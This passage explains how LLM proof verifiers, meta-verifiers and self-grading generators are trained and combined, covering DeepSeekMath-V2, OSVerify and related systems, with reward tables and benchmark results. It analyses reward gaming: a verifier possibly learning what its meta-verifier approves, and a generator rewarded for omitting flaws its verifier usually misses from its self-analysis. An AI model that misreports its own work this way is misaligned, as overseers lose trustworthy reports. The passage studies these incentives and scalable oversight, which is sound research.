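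An expert would give a score of 0 to the false proof that n² + n + 41 is always prime. To illustrate the effect, the table gives the reward for five possible analyses of this proof, assuming each has the right format and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Objection in the analysis | Verifier's score | Reward without R_meta | R_meta | Reward with R_meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 40 gives 41² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
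| 71 is divisible by 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| n = 40 gives 41², treated as a minor error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without R_meta, the real objection and the invented one both earn 1. With it, the invented one earns nothing.

The last row shows a limit of the method. The meta-verifier gives its top rating to an analysis that misses the error completely, because the analysis contains no false objection. Only the expert's score keeps the reward at 0, and the system has no expert score when it works on a new problem.

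### How DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier

DeepSeek first trained a verifier on scores alone. Mathematicians then rated the quality of the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek trained a separate model to predict those ratings. As before, closer predictions earned higher rewards.

The meta-verifier checks whether the proof contains what the verifier's analysis attributes to it, whether each objection is valid, whether the analysis is worded accurately, and whether the score fits the objections. It doesn't have to solve the problem or decide whether the proof is correct. Its rating depends mostly on whether the objections are valid. If all of them are false, the rating is 0, and if only some are false, it is 0.5. If they are all valid, or there are none, the rating is 1 unless the wording or the score is wrong, which lowers it to 0.5.

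This scale is coarse. An analysis with one real objection and five invented ones gets the same 0.5 as an analysis with five real objections and one invented one, although the second would be far more useful to a generator.

DeepSeek then continued training the verifier with R_meta in the reward. The training data included both the proofs experts had scored and the analyses they had rated, so the verifier also learned to do the meta-verifier's job. Shao and colleagues say that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one and takes models fewer examples to learn.

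The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, while the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier had just been rewarded in training for high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the rise may come from learning what the meta-verifier tends to approve. Ratings by mathematicians on fresh analyses would have been better evidence.

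The averages also include analyses that raise no objections, which normally get a score of 1 automatically. If half of the analyses raised none, for example, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92, so the original problem with invented objections may have been worse than the 0.85 average indicates.

Better reasons did not make the scores more accurate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *OmniVerifier-M1*, where they trained a model to judge whether an image matches a description. Multiplying the reward for the verdict by a reward for the explanation barely made the verdicts more accurate. They point out that this rewards the explanation only when the verdict is right, so a model that often gets the verdict wrong learns little about explaining. Training the two skills as separate tasks worked better. The problem is probably milder for DeepSeek,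 whose verifier was already trained on scores and gets half the score reward for being one level off.

R_meta may also make an unsure verifier more lenient. In an earlier example, a verifier put the chance of an expert score of 0 at 40%, of 0.5 at 25% and of 1 at 35%, and its best answer was 0.5. Suppose that its objections are real whenever the proof is flawed and invented whenever the proof is complete, and that the meta-verifier halves the reward if the score doesn't fit the fault. The average reward is then 0.463 for answering 0, 0.350 for answering 0.5 and 0.475 for answering 1, so the verifier does best by accepting the proof, even though it is probably flawed.

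This happens because R_meta mostly reduces the reward for analyses that raise objections. Shao and colleagues report unchanged accuracy, but such a shift could still have occurred if fewer false rejects offset more false accepts.

### Reviewing objections without training

Huang and Yang use no training, so their optional review of the bug report only affects how the generator revises the proof. After the review deletes the mistaken entries, the generator checks the remaining ones. If it disagrees with one, Huang and Yang encourage it in the instructions to rewrite the passage so that the misunderstanding is less likely to recur.

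Huang and Yang compare this to peer review, where an author may clarify a passage because a referee misread it. An invented objection then takes some time to address but may lead to a clearer proof. They don't report how many false objections the review removes, or how many real ones it removes by mistake.

### Giving the meta-verifier an expert's notes

The meta-verifier used by Kong and colleagues has an easier task than DeepSeek's, because it only compares the verifier's objections with an expert's notes. Its instructions are to treat the notes as the truth and not to grade the proof again.

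Its 96.7% agreement with human assessors is therefore weak evidence of how well a meta-verifier works without such notes. The model, GPT-OSS-120B, rejected only 39% of the flawed proofs when Kong and colleagues tested it as a verifier.

The notes mark the first fatal error and any minor errors before it. They determine the reward in training:

- 1 for accepting a sound proof, or for finding all the marked errors in a flawed one without adding any significant false objection.
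- 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing some minor ones or adding a few small false objections.
- 0.5 for rejecting a flawed proof without finding its fatal error.
- 0 for the wrong verdict.

The claim that 71 is divisible by 7 would still earn 0.5 here, so the loophole is only half closed. But a verifier now loses reward for missing the main error, even if all its other objections are valid. DeepSeek's meta-verifier can't impose that penalty because it has no list of the errors the verifier should have found.

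The training set combined expert-annotated proofs with the repaired ones described earlier, which strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 had checked. During training, the verifier analysed each proof 16 times, and the meta-verifier rated every analysis. Unlike DeepSeek's verifier, the finished verifier also gets a reference solution.

To find out whether rewarding good reasons helps, they also trained a version rewarded only for its verdict and tested both versions on the same 94 proofs.

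| Training | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |

Rewarding the verifier for its reasons helped it reject more flawed proofs without rejecting more sound ones. But the two trained versions differ by only 4.8 points, which amounts to fewer than five proofs in a set of this size. Later changes to the training data raised the balanced F1 by another ten points, to 79.1, so the choice of proofs seems to have mattered more than the reward for reasons.

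This approach depends on notes that experts have already written. A new proof has no such notes, so the meta-verifier can't check objections to it.

### Judging one objection at a time

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system for cases where people will read every proof that passes. Sound proofs are rare on hard problems, so rejecting one by mistake is a serious loss. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on false rejects first, then try to reject as many flawed proofs as possible within that limit.

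OSVerify separates the search for errors from the decision about whether they are real:

1. The system divides the proof into two parts and each of those into two again, unless a part is too simple to split. Counting the whole proof, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. A proposer looks for errors in each piece, with the full proof still in view.
3. A validator, which does the job of a meta-verifier, receives the problem, the full proof and one objection. It labels the objection as not real, minor or substantial, where "substantial" means serious enough to reject the proof. It does this 16 times for each objection.
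4. The system rejects the proof if enough of the 16 votes on any one objection are "substantial".

In symbols, if p(e) is the share of "substantial" votes for objection e, the proof gets the rejection score

s = max p(e),

taken over all of its objections, and the system rejects the proof when s reaches a threshold t. With no objections, s is 0.

Suppose three objections get 2, 5 and 14 of the 16 votes. The rejection score is 14/16, or 0.875, which is above a threshold of 0.8, so the proof is rejected. If the proposer had missed the third objection, the score would be 5/16, or about 0.31, and the proof would pass.

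This avoids a weakness of each voting rule from the previous section. Under majority voting, a flaw that only one check in seven detects is outvoted. Here, once the proposer detects it, all 16 votes are about that flaw. Under unanimous voting, one bad objection is enough to reject a sound proof, but here the validator must also confirm the objection repeatedly.

The validator's instructions are meant to make it hard for a bad objection to succeed. The validator has to restate the exact claim that the objection disputes and check that any counterexample satisfies all of the claim's assumptions. It also has to distinguish a missing explanation from a false statement.

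#### Is judging one objection easier?

Nie and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge whole proofs and single objections from FirstProof-Eval, a set of solutions to research-level problems, voting 15 times in each case. The model's AUROC was 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on single objections, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For whole proofs, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed proof gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen sound one. For objections, it is the chance that a substantial error gets a higher score than a minor or invented one.

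This supports the idea that checking a specific error is easier than finding one, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The first uses human judgments of the proofs as its standard, while the second uses another model's judgments, those of GPT-6 Astra, about which objections were substantial. The figures also come from different items, and some invented objections may be easy to dismiss. The 0.90 excludes errors that the proposer never found.

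#### Results at a fixed rate of false rejects

The full test used three sets of proofs. Putnam100 has 50 official solutions to Putnam problems and 58 flawed solutions by models. Hard2Verify, the olympiad benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, has 37 sound and 163 flawed solutions after some label corrections. FirstProof-Eval has 35 sound and 59 flawed ones. The table shows the share of flawed proofs that GPT-OSS-120B rejected. The "voting" column combines 16 verdicts on each whole proof, using the most favourable threshold the limit allows.

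| Test set | Limit on false rejects | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.8% |
| Putnam100 | 5% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Putnam100 | 10% | 45.5% | 77.9% | 92.3% |
| Hard2Verify | 0% | 60.9% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 5% | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Hard2Verify | 10% | 75.6% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 0% | 29.5% | 50.4% | 57.8% |
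| FirstProof-Eval | 5% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 10% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 62.7% |

At the 5% limit, voting let through 61.6% of the flawed proofs in Putnam100, while OSVerify let through 29.6%, a reduction of 52%. The reductions on the other two sets were 50% and 34%. The average across the three sets is 46%, which Nie and colleagues report as the reduction in human review. With the trained validator, the average reduction is 57%.

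Both percentages count only the flawed proofs that reach a reader, who also has to read the sound ones. If one proof in ten is sound and the error rates match those for FirstProof-Eval at the 5% limit, a reader goes through about 7.1 proofs for each sound one under voting and 5.0 under OSVerify. OSVerify therefore reduces the total number of proofs to read by about 30%, compared with 34% for flawed proofs alone.

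The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, because increasing the number of votes on whole proofs from 16 to 64 brought no improvement at the 5% limit on Putnam100 or FirstProof-Eval.

But the sets are small. A 5% limit allows two false rejects in Putnam100 and one in each of the others, so a single sound proof can change a whole row. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same proofs they tested on. When they set the threshold on 100 other Putnam solutions, aiming for at most 5% false rejects, OSVerify wrongly rejected two of the 50 sound proofs and caught 45 of the 58 flawed ones (78%). The same procedure gave voting a threshold so high that it rejected nothing.

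The zeros in the first row show that, without training, no threshold could protect all 50 sound proofs, so the validator upheld an objection to at least one of them in all 16 votes. More votes would not have helped, because the validator was consistently wrong about that proof.

Nie and colleagues trained the validator on 1,687 objections. They counted every objection to a sound proof as a wrong reason to reject it. An objection to a flawed proof could still be wrong, so they had a model with access to the reference solution judge each one five times, and kept those it called substantial at least three times. Leaving out this check lowered the share of flawed proofs rejected on Putnam100 from 89.6% to 84.8% at the 5% limit, and made a smaller difference elsewhere.

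Training helped most on Putnam100, where all the sound proofs are official solutions and all the flawed ones come from models. The training data included other Putnam solutions, so the validator may have learned to trust the style of an official solution. The gain on FirstProof-Eval is smaller but more convincing, because that set mixes human and model solutions and wasn't used in training.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

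DeepSeek also uses meta-verification to produce training data. As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and experts take longer to grade its proofs. DeepSeek first helped the experts by giving them several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. Shao and colleagues then realised that an expert who checks the objections in these analyses is doing the meta-verifier's job, so the model could do it instead.

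The automatic process has three steps:

1. The verifier analyses a proof n times.
2. For each analysis with a score of 0 or 0.5, the system runs m meta-checks. The analysis is valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. The system looks at the analyses with the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis of the proof contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or passes it to an expert.

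Shao and colleagues give no values for n, m and k. The examples below use n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2.

| Scores in the eight analyses | Result of the meta-checks | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Five 0s, two 0.5s, one 1 | Four of the 0s are valid | 0 |
| One 0.5, seven 1s | The 0.5 is not valid | 1 |
| One 0, seven 1s | The 0 is valid | None, since k = 2 |
| One 0, four 0.5s, three 1s | The 0 is not valid, the 0.5s are | None |
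| Eight 1s | Nothing to check | 1 |

In the fourth case, the proof probably deserves 0.5, but a single invented fatal error blocks that label. The rule loses some usable proofs to avoid wrong labels.

A proof gets a label of 0 or 0.5 only if k analyses are confirmed, while it gets a 1 if the search finds no flaw. Raising k makes the low labels more reliable, and raising n gives the verifier more chances to find a flaw. But if the verifier can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, a proof with only that kind of flaw will get a 1 whatever m and k are.

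Such a mistake can also carry over into later training. The flawed proof is used as an example of a complete proof, so the next verifier learns to accept it and then labels the next batch. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek used only automatic labels. No expert was there to settle disputed faults, so proofs with such faults presumably dropped out of the data, although a verifier could learn the most from these borderline cases.

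Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts but give no figures, and good agreement alone does not rule out this problem. Overall agreement could be high simply because most of the proofs were easy. The most important figure is how often experts find a flaw in a proof that the system labelled 1.

### Flaws that the verifier never raises

Under DeepSeek's instructions, the meta-verifier must treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. This keeps its task narrow and easy to learn, but leaves decisions to accept a proof unreviewed.

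A proof from Kong and colleagues' benchmark shows how a serious flaw can go unnoticed. It tries to show that, among all smooth closed curves around a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The proof shows that any shortest curve must have constant curvature and therefore be a circle, but it never shows that a shortest curve exists. The expert marked this omission as a fatal error. An earlier step also has a harmless mistake in a sign convention.

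Suppose a verifier finds only the sign mistake and gives the proof 0.5. The objection is real and the score fits it, so DeepSeek's meta-verifier should rate the analysis 1. If all the other analyses match it, the automatic process labels the proof 0.5, although an expert would give it 0. Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier would detect what the verifier missed, but only because an expert has already written it down.

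Removing invented objections can also create new false accepts, because a verifier sometimes rejects a flawed proof for a bad reason, and the proof may pass once the system drops that objection. In the tests described earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 71% of flawed proofs, but only 56% for reasons that matched the experts' notes well enough. A perfect meta-verifier could let through up to 15 more of every 100 flawed proofs. The actual number would be lower, because some of the mismatched objections were probably real but secondary.

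A meta-verifier therefore needs a verifier that searches widely for errors. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify stayed at about 85% however loose the limit on false rejects, and training the validator didn't help. Nie and colleagues explain that the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the real errors the proposer found. The remaining flawed proofs passed because the proposer missed their errors.

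Better objections raised this ceiling. Nie and colleagues replaced their own objections with those from the block-by-block checker in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. At the 5% limit, their method rejected 94.4% of the flawed proofs in Hard2Verify, compared with 89.6% from taking a vote of that checker's verdicts.

### Would a fourth checker help?

Another model could check the meta-verifier's decisions, and a further model could check that one, but each new layer has less to correct. Suppose that a verifier finds the real flaw in 80 of 100 flawed proofs and that the meta-verifier confirms 76 of those 80 objections. A perfect checker of the meta-verifier could restore the other four. It couldn't catch the flaws the verifier missed in the remaining 20 proofs unless it searched the proofs itself, which would make it a second verifier.

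*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested longer chains of review with people. Each reviewer saw two answers or reviews from the level below, along with everything before them, and then answered the question themselves. On 64 multiple-choice questions in school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for the first answers to 82.5% for reviews, 90.6% for reviews of reviews and 93.8% at the next level.

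That last level corresponds to a fourth checker. Part of its gain comes from more people having worked on the question. When Wen and colleagues instead took a majority vote among reviews of reviews, with about the same total effort, accuracy was 91.2%. The extra level improved on that vote by less than two questions out of 64.

The results were less encouraging when people reviewed AI models' work. Wen and colleagues tried two subjects and two model sizes, and the extra level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations. They also had small models review their own work on hard questions. When both reviews a model received were wrong, its next review was right less than 5% of the time. These models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, are much weaker than current ones, so the exact figures are out of date. But the same problem could affect any chain in which each checker relies on the previous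 one.

Extra computation may be better used for independent checks than for another layer of review. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) compared the two as ways of labelling the steps in mathematical solutions. They trained a checker on each set of labels and tested how well each checker located errors that human experts had marked.

| How the labels were made | F1, checker gives verdicts only | F1, checker also explains |
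|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Vote of 16 checks on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| The same vote, then a critique and revision of the chosen check | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote of 16 checks on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Adding a critique after the vote raised the score by 0.3 in one case and lowered it by 1.3 in the other. Voting on each step scored best in both cases. These results may not hold for olympiad proofs, because the problems were easier than most of those discussed here and the trained checkers were not reasoning models.

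OSVerify did gain a lot from a separate reviewing stage, probably in part because it first collects objections from many parts of the proof and then votes on each one. Rahman and colleagues had a model critique a single finished analysis, which gave the model much less to review.

### Where people still set the standard

The last checker in a chain has to be compared with something outside the chain, however long the chain is. DeepSeek used experts' scores for proofs and their ratings of analyses, at least until the last two rounds. Kong and colleagues have expert notes for every original training proof. OSVerify uses reference solutions and human verdicts for training, and proofs known to be sound for setting its threshold. Of these systems, only Kong and colleagues' has a published rate of agreement between its meta-verifier and people, and that rate is for a meta-verifier that could see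 the expert's notes.

People also have to decide how much rigour a proof needs. For FirstProof-Eval, Nie and colleagues instructed the validator to accept expert-level sketches, so a missing derivation is minor as long as the proof gives a coherent route to the result. For Hard2Verify, omitting a necessary, nontrivial argument is a reason to reject the proof. The same valid objection can therefore lead to rejection under one standard but not the other, and another checker could not determine which standard is right.

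Human verdicts can also be wrong. Experts originally marked 42 solutions in Hard2Verify as fully correct. Nie and colleagues rechecked the set and found that five of them were flawed, which another expert confirmed. One solution claimed that if a rectangle is cut into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. One wide rectangle placed above two narrow ones is a counterexample.

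If those five labels had stayed in place, a verifier that made no mistakes would have seemed to reject 12% of the sound proofs and would have failed even the 10% limit.

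## How the generator uses grades in training and in repeated revision

Shao and colleagues train DeepSeek's generator to write a proof and grade it in the same response, using the same rubric as the verifier. The reward depends partly on the verifier's score for the proof and partly on how well the generator grades it.

### Why the generator learns to grade itself

DeepSeekMath-V2 can write at most about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in one response, which is often too few for a complete and rigorous proof on the hardest olympiad problems. It then needs further attempts, and each one is more useful if its input describes what was wrong with the previous one.

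At first, when Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and judge it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. But it could improve a proof when given the verifier's objections.

DeepSeek's instructions for the generator include the verifier's rubric. The generator must try to fix every fault it finds, then present its best proof, followed by an analysis of that proof and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. It may give itself a 1 only if it finds no faults. It may submit a proof with faults it could not repair, as long as it reports them. The instructions say that the worst possible response is a wrong proof passed off as correct. They also warn of a penalty for cheating, which is applied through the reward.

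### The self-evaluation reward

The generator's reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z).

R_format is 1 if the response contains both a proof and a self-analysis in the required form, and 0 otherwise. R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, also written s. R_Z measures the quality of the self-analysis:

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta,

where s′ is the score the generator gives itself and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-analysis. This has the same form as the verifier's own reward, except that the verifier's score now takes the place of the expert's.

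The table works out the reward for seven cases, assuming the right format and a meta-verifier that makes no mistakes.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-analysis | R_Z | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calls the proof complete | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Gives 0 and names the real error | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Gives 0 but names only an invented error | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Calls the proof complete | 0.5 | 0.50 |
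| 0.5 | Gives 0.5 and names the real minor error | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | Gives 0 and names an invented error | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | Calls the proof complete | 1 | 1 |

The generator receives a reward of 0 if it calls a wrong proof correct and 0.24 if it accurately reports the error. It receives 1 if it repairs the error and recognises the result as correct, so it gains far more from fixing an error than from reporting it. The incentive to report minor errors is weaker because an accurate report adds only 0.12.

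The self-analysis also lets the generator learn from problems it can't yet solve. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a problem, all wrong, and reports the real error in only two. If the proof's score were the whole reward, all eight attempts would get 0, and the generator would learn nothing from them. With the self-analysis included, the two accurate reports get 0.24 each, and the average across all eight is 0.06. The version of GRPO described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) subtracts this average from each reward. That leaves +0.18 for the accurate reports and −0.06 for the other six, so training favours the accurate reports.

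NVIDIA's open system for the 2026 IMO, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), largely follows DeepSeek's design but drops the self-analysis reward by setting its weight to 0 and the weight of the proof's score to 1. The team trained on 9,597 problems that their starting model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, had solved in one to three of four attempts, so a group of attempts at one of these problems was likely to contain both good and bad proofs. Neither NVIDIA nor DeepSeek reports a comparison between generators trained with and without the self-analysis reward, so its contribution is unknown.

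### When the verifier misses the flaw

The reward compares the generator's score with the verifier's score, whether or not the proof is actually correct. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw but the verifier gives it a 1. If the generator reports the flaw and gives the proof a 0, then 1 − |0 − 1| = 0, so R_Z is 0 however accurate the report is, and the total reward is 0.76. If the generator leaves the flaw out and gives the proof a 1, the two scores match. The meta-verifier accepts any analysis that raises no objections, so R_Z is 1 and the total reward is 1, which is 0.24 more than the generator gets for reporting the flaw.

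Whether reporting pays on average depends on how often the verifier finds that kind of flaw. Let q be the chance that it does and scores the proof 0, and suppose that otherwise it scores the proof 1. The average rewards are

- 0.24q + 0.76(1 − q) for reporting the flaw
- 1 − q for leaving it out.

Reporting the flaw changes the expected reward by 0.24(2q − 1), where q is the probability that the verifier catches the flaw, so reporting increases the expected reward only if q is above 0.5. At q = 0.8, the expected reward is 0.344 with reporting and 0.2 without it. At q = 0.3, it is 0.604 with reporting and 0.7 without it. Changing the weights would not move this threshold, because a larger weight on the self-analysis raises the gain and the loss from reporting in the same proportion.

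Training makes the generator's self-analyses more likely to leave out flaws that the verifier usually misses, even if the generator isn't knowingly deceiving anyone. Its check of its own work may therefore become least reliable on those flaws. Shao and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, but their training procedure partly addresses it by also improving the verifier.

### Alternating between verifier and generator

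DeepSeek trained the two roles in turn, over several rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. DeepSeek trains the verifier on the labelled proofs available so far.
2. The generator starts as a copy of that verifier, and DeepSeek trains it to write proofs, with the reward above.
3. The improved generator produces new proofs. Experts label them or, in the last two rounds, the automatic process described earlier does.
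4. DeepSeek combines both abilities in one model through rejection fine-tuning. In this method, a model produces many outputs, the developer discards the poor ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. The combined model is the starting point for the next verifier.

The generator starts from the verifier, so it has already been trained to apply the rubric and find faults. Its new proofs then help improve the verifier. A single verifier run may miss a subtle mistake, but if enough other runs find it, the proof gets a low label and can be used to train the next verifier.

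Improving the verifier between rounds can correct the generator's incentive to leave flaws unreported. If the verifier catches a kind of flaw 30% of the time in one round and 60% in the next, reporting that flaw goes from lowering the generator's reward to raising it. The incentive doesn't change for a flaw that no verifier run finds, because the automatic process labels the proof as complete.

Shao and colleagues don't report scores for individual rounds, so their final results can't show whether the later rounds, which used no human labels, helped as much as the earlier ones.

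### Revising one proof in sequence

The simplest way to use the trained generator is to let it revise a proof according to its own analysis:

1. The generator writes a proof and a self-analysis.
2. If it gives itself a 1, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, it receives the problem again, together with its previous response, and writes a new version that addresses the faults it found.
4. This continues for up to eight attempts, meaning one first draft and seven revisions.

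The process uses no separate verifier. Each new attempt gives the generator another 128,000 tokens to work with, as well as feedback.

Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO Shortlist, the proposals from which the organisers choose the contest problems. They ran 32 threads on each problem, each with its own first draft. As they raised the limit on attempts from one to eight, the average score of the final proofs rose substantially. They also selected the proof with the highest self-assigned score for each problem, and these proofs scored much better than the average thread.

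They conclude that the generator can reliably tell good proofs from flawed ones. But the scores in this test come from a majority vote of 32 runs of DeepSeek's own verifier. Training had rewarded the generator for predicting that verifier's scores, so the test mainly shows that it can also predict them on new problems. If the generator and the verifier overlook the same flaw, the proof counts as a success. Scores from mathematicians on the same proofs would have been better evidence.

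### Searching with a pool of proofs

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek uses a much larger search, at a correspondingly higher price. One model does all the writing and checking, but the checks are now separate runs that see only the finished proof:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and produces 64 analyses of each. All the proofs go into a pool.
2. The system picks the 64 proofs in the pool with the highest average scores.
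3. It pairs each of these proofs with eight of its analyses. The choice is random but gives priority to analyses that found a fault, meaning those with a score of 0 or 0.5.
4. For each pair, the model writes one revised proof. One round can therefore add 512 new proofs to the pool.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until a proof passes all 64 checks, or for up to 16 rounds.

Suppose that 60 of a proof's 64 analyses give it a 1 and the other four give it a 0 for the same gap. A majority vote would accept this proof. In the search, the four critical analyses should be among the eight that lead to revisions, so the generator still receives a report of a fault found in only one analysis in 16. Older proofs also stay in the pool, so if a revision makes a proof worse, the system can return to the earlier version. Sequential revision cannot do this within a thread.

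The ranking gives less weight to rare objections. The proof in this example has an average of 0.94, so it ranks far above a proof with one small omission that all 64 checks score at 0.5. If the four critical analyses are right, the first proof may need much more work than the second. Moshkov and colleagues found that, when a proof's scores conflicted, the lowest score often reflected a real gap that was not apparent from the average.

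They therefore tried ranking proofs by how few scores of 0 they had, and compared this with the usual ranking on 51 olympiad problems that had no accepted proof after the first round. In the first round of revision, the new ranking led to accepted proofs for 22 problems, compared with 18 for the usual ranking, but both methods ended at 44.

Two ways of combining ideas from several proofs did no better. In one, the generator received lessons drawn from all earlier attempts at the problem and finished with accepted proofs for 42 problems, compared with 44 for the usual method. In the other, it merged four different proofs into one. After one round on 47 problems, this produced accepted proofs for 22, the same number as revising one proof at a time.

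A few early checks evidently don't reliably predict which first drafts can be revised into accepted proofs. Moshkov and colleagues tested keeping only the best 32 first drafts after three checks each instead of the nominal 64. They took problems that the full search had solved only after revision and traced each accepted proof back to its first draft. The quicker selection would have discarded that draft in 44% of cases. Human experts graded 14 of the proofs that would have been lost and found 13 fully correct.

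Other teams run the DeepSeek search with different settings. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 128 proofs, kept the best 32, wrote four revisions of each and stopped after at most eight rounds. They call these DeepSeekMath-V2's default settings, although Shao and colleagues describe a larger search. Two results "with the DeepSeekMath-V2 pipeline" may therefore come from quite different amounts of computation.

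The NVIDIA system for the 2026 IMO adds variety to the first round. It uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra: the original, one trained by reinforcement learning, and one trained to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proofs, revisions and checks. Each version writes 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, for a total of 384. The prompts suggest different strategies, such as proving small lemmas first or comparing several routes before choosing one.

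Moshkov and colleagues found the variety from combining two versions of a model more useful than extra attempts by one. On 30 test problems, doubling the reinforcement-learning version's attempts from 128 to 256 raised the total score of the best proofs from 135 to 139 out of 210. Keeping the original 128 attempts and adding 64 by the imitation-trained version used about the same number of tokens and raised the score to 159.

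### Huang and Yang's six-step loop

Without training, Huang and Yang can't reward a model for grading itself accurately, so they ask for this in the prompt. If the model can't find a complete solution, it must not guess or hide gaps, and should present only partial results that it can prove, such as a key lemma or one full case. Their loop then has six steps:

1. The model writes a first solution.
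2. It reviews and improves that solution, before any separate check.
3. The same model, now with the verifier's prompt, writes a bug report.
4. An optional review deletes mistaken entries from the report.
5. The model revises the solution according to the report, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts the solution after five consecutive passes, or rejects it if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing.

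Step 2 exists because a model can reason for only so long in one request. Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited to 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and Huang and Yang observed that proving even a trivial fact could take a few thousand. The first step almost always used all of them, and the solutions they sampled from it were mostly poor. Step 2 gave the model another 32,768 tokens, and they saw clear improvements. Some of the gain from such a loop therefore comes from extra reasoning time and not from the verifier's objections.

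The loop works on one solution at a time and uses a single report for each revision, unlike DeepSeek's large search. If a run fails, the system starts again with a new first solution. Huang and Yang run the loop several times for each problem, in parallel or one after another.

### How much revision adds

Moshkov and colleagues measured the effect of revision on the same 30 problems, 20 of them newly written for the purpose. Three models from other companies, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, graded each proof out of 7 without a reference solution. These grades are external because none of the three models took part in the search. The first two columns count only proofs that the pipeline's own verifiers had accepted. The last column also includes the best remaining proof for each problem with no accepted proof.

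| Models in the search | Accepted proofs, round 1 | Accepted proofs, round 8 | All problems, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 47 | 152 | 180 |
| Trained by imitation | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| All three | 91 | 167 | 188 |

With all three models, revision improved the proofs by about 30 points out of 210. The best first-round proofs for all 30 problems, accepted or not, scored 158, and the comparable figure after eight rounds was 188. This comparison is slightly rough because Moshkov and colleagues used fewer checks to pick the first-round proofs. The score for accepted proofs rose by 76 points, from 91 to 167, and reached that level by the third round. That rise overstates how much revision improved the proofs, because a problem adds nothing to this score until the verifiers accept a proof.

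Even the 30 points may be more than a typical set of problems would show. Ten of the 30 problems had needed three to eight rounds in a preliminary run with the original model, so revision was already known to help on many problems in the set.

Yang and colleagues saw a gain of similar size with a much smaller model, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. Its score on IMO-ProofBench Advanced rose from 40.7% after the first round to 53.4% after the fifth. The grader was another model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

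### DeepSeekMath-V2's results and who graded them

DeepSeekMath-V2 achieved its contest results with the large search. Human experts then marked the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems, 83.3% | Mathematical experts, unnamed |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6 problems and part of a fifth, 73.8% | Mathematical experts, unnamed |
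| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 problems and most of the last, 118/120 | Mathematical experts, unnamed |
| IMO-ProofBench Basic | 99.0% | DeepSeek's own experts |
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced | 61.9% | DeepSeek's own experts |

The first two results reach the gold-medal standard, but the marks are not official contest marks. At the CMO, China's national championship, four full solutions account for 66.7% of the marks, so the fifth problem earned about three sevenths of its marks. The two points lost at the Putnam were for minor errors in one proof.

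Shao and colleagues say that the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that the generator typically identified the real faults in the others. This is encouraging, but "typically" allows for exceptions. They don't say whether any flawed proof also passed all 64 checks, which a user would need to know when no expert has marked the proof.

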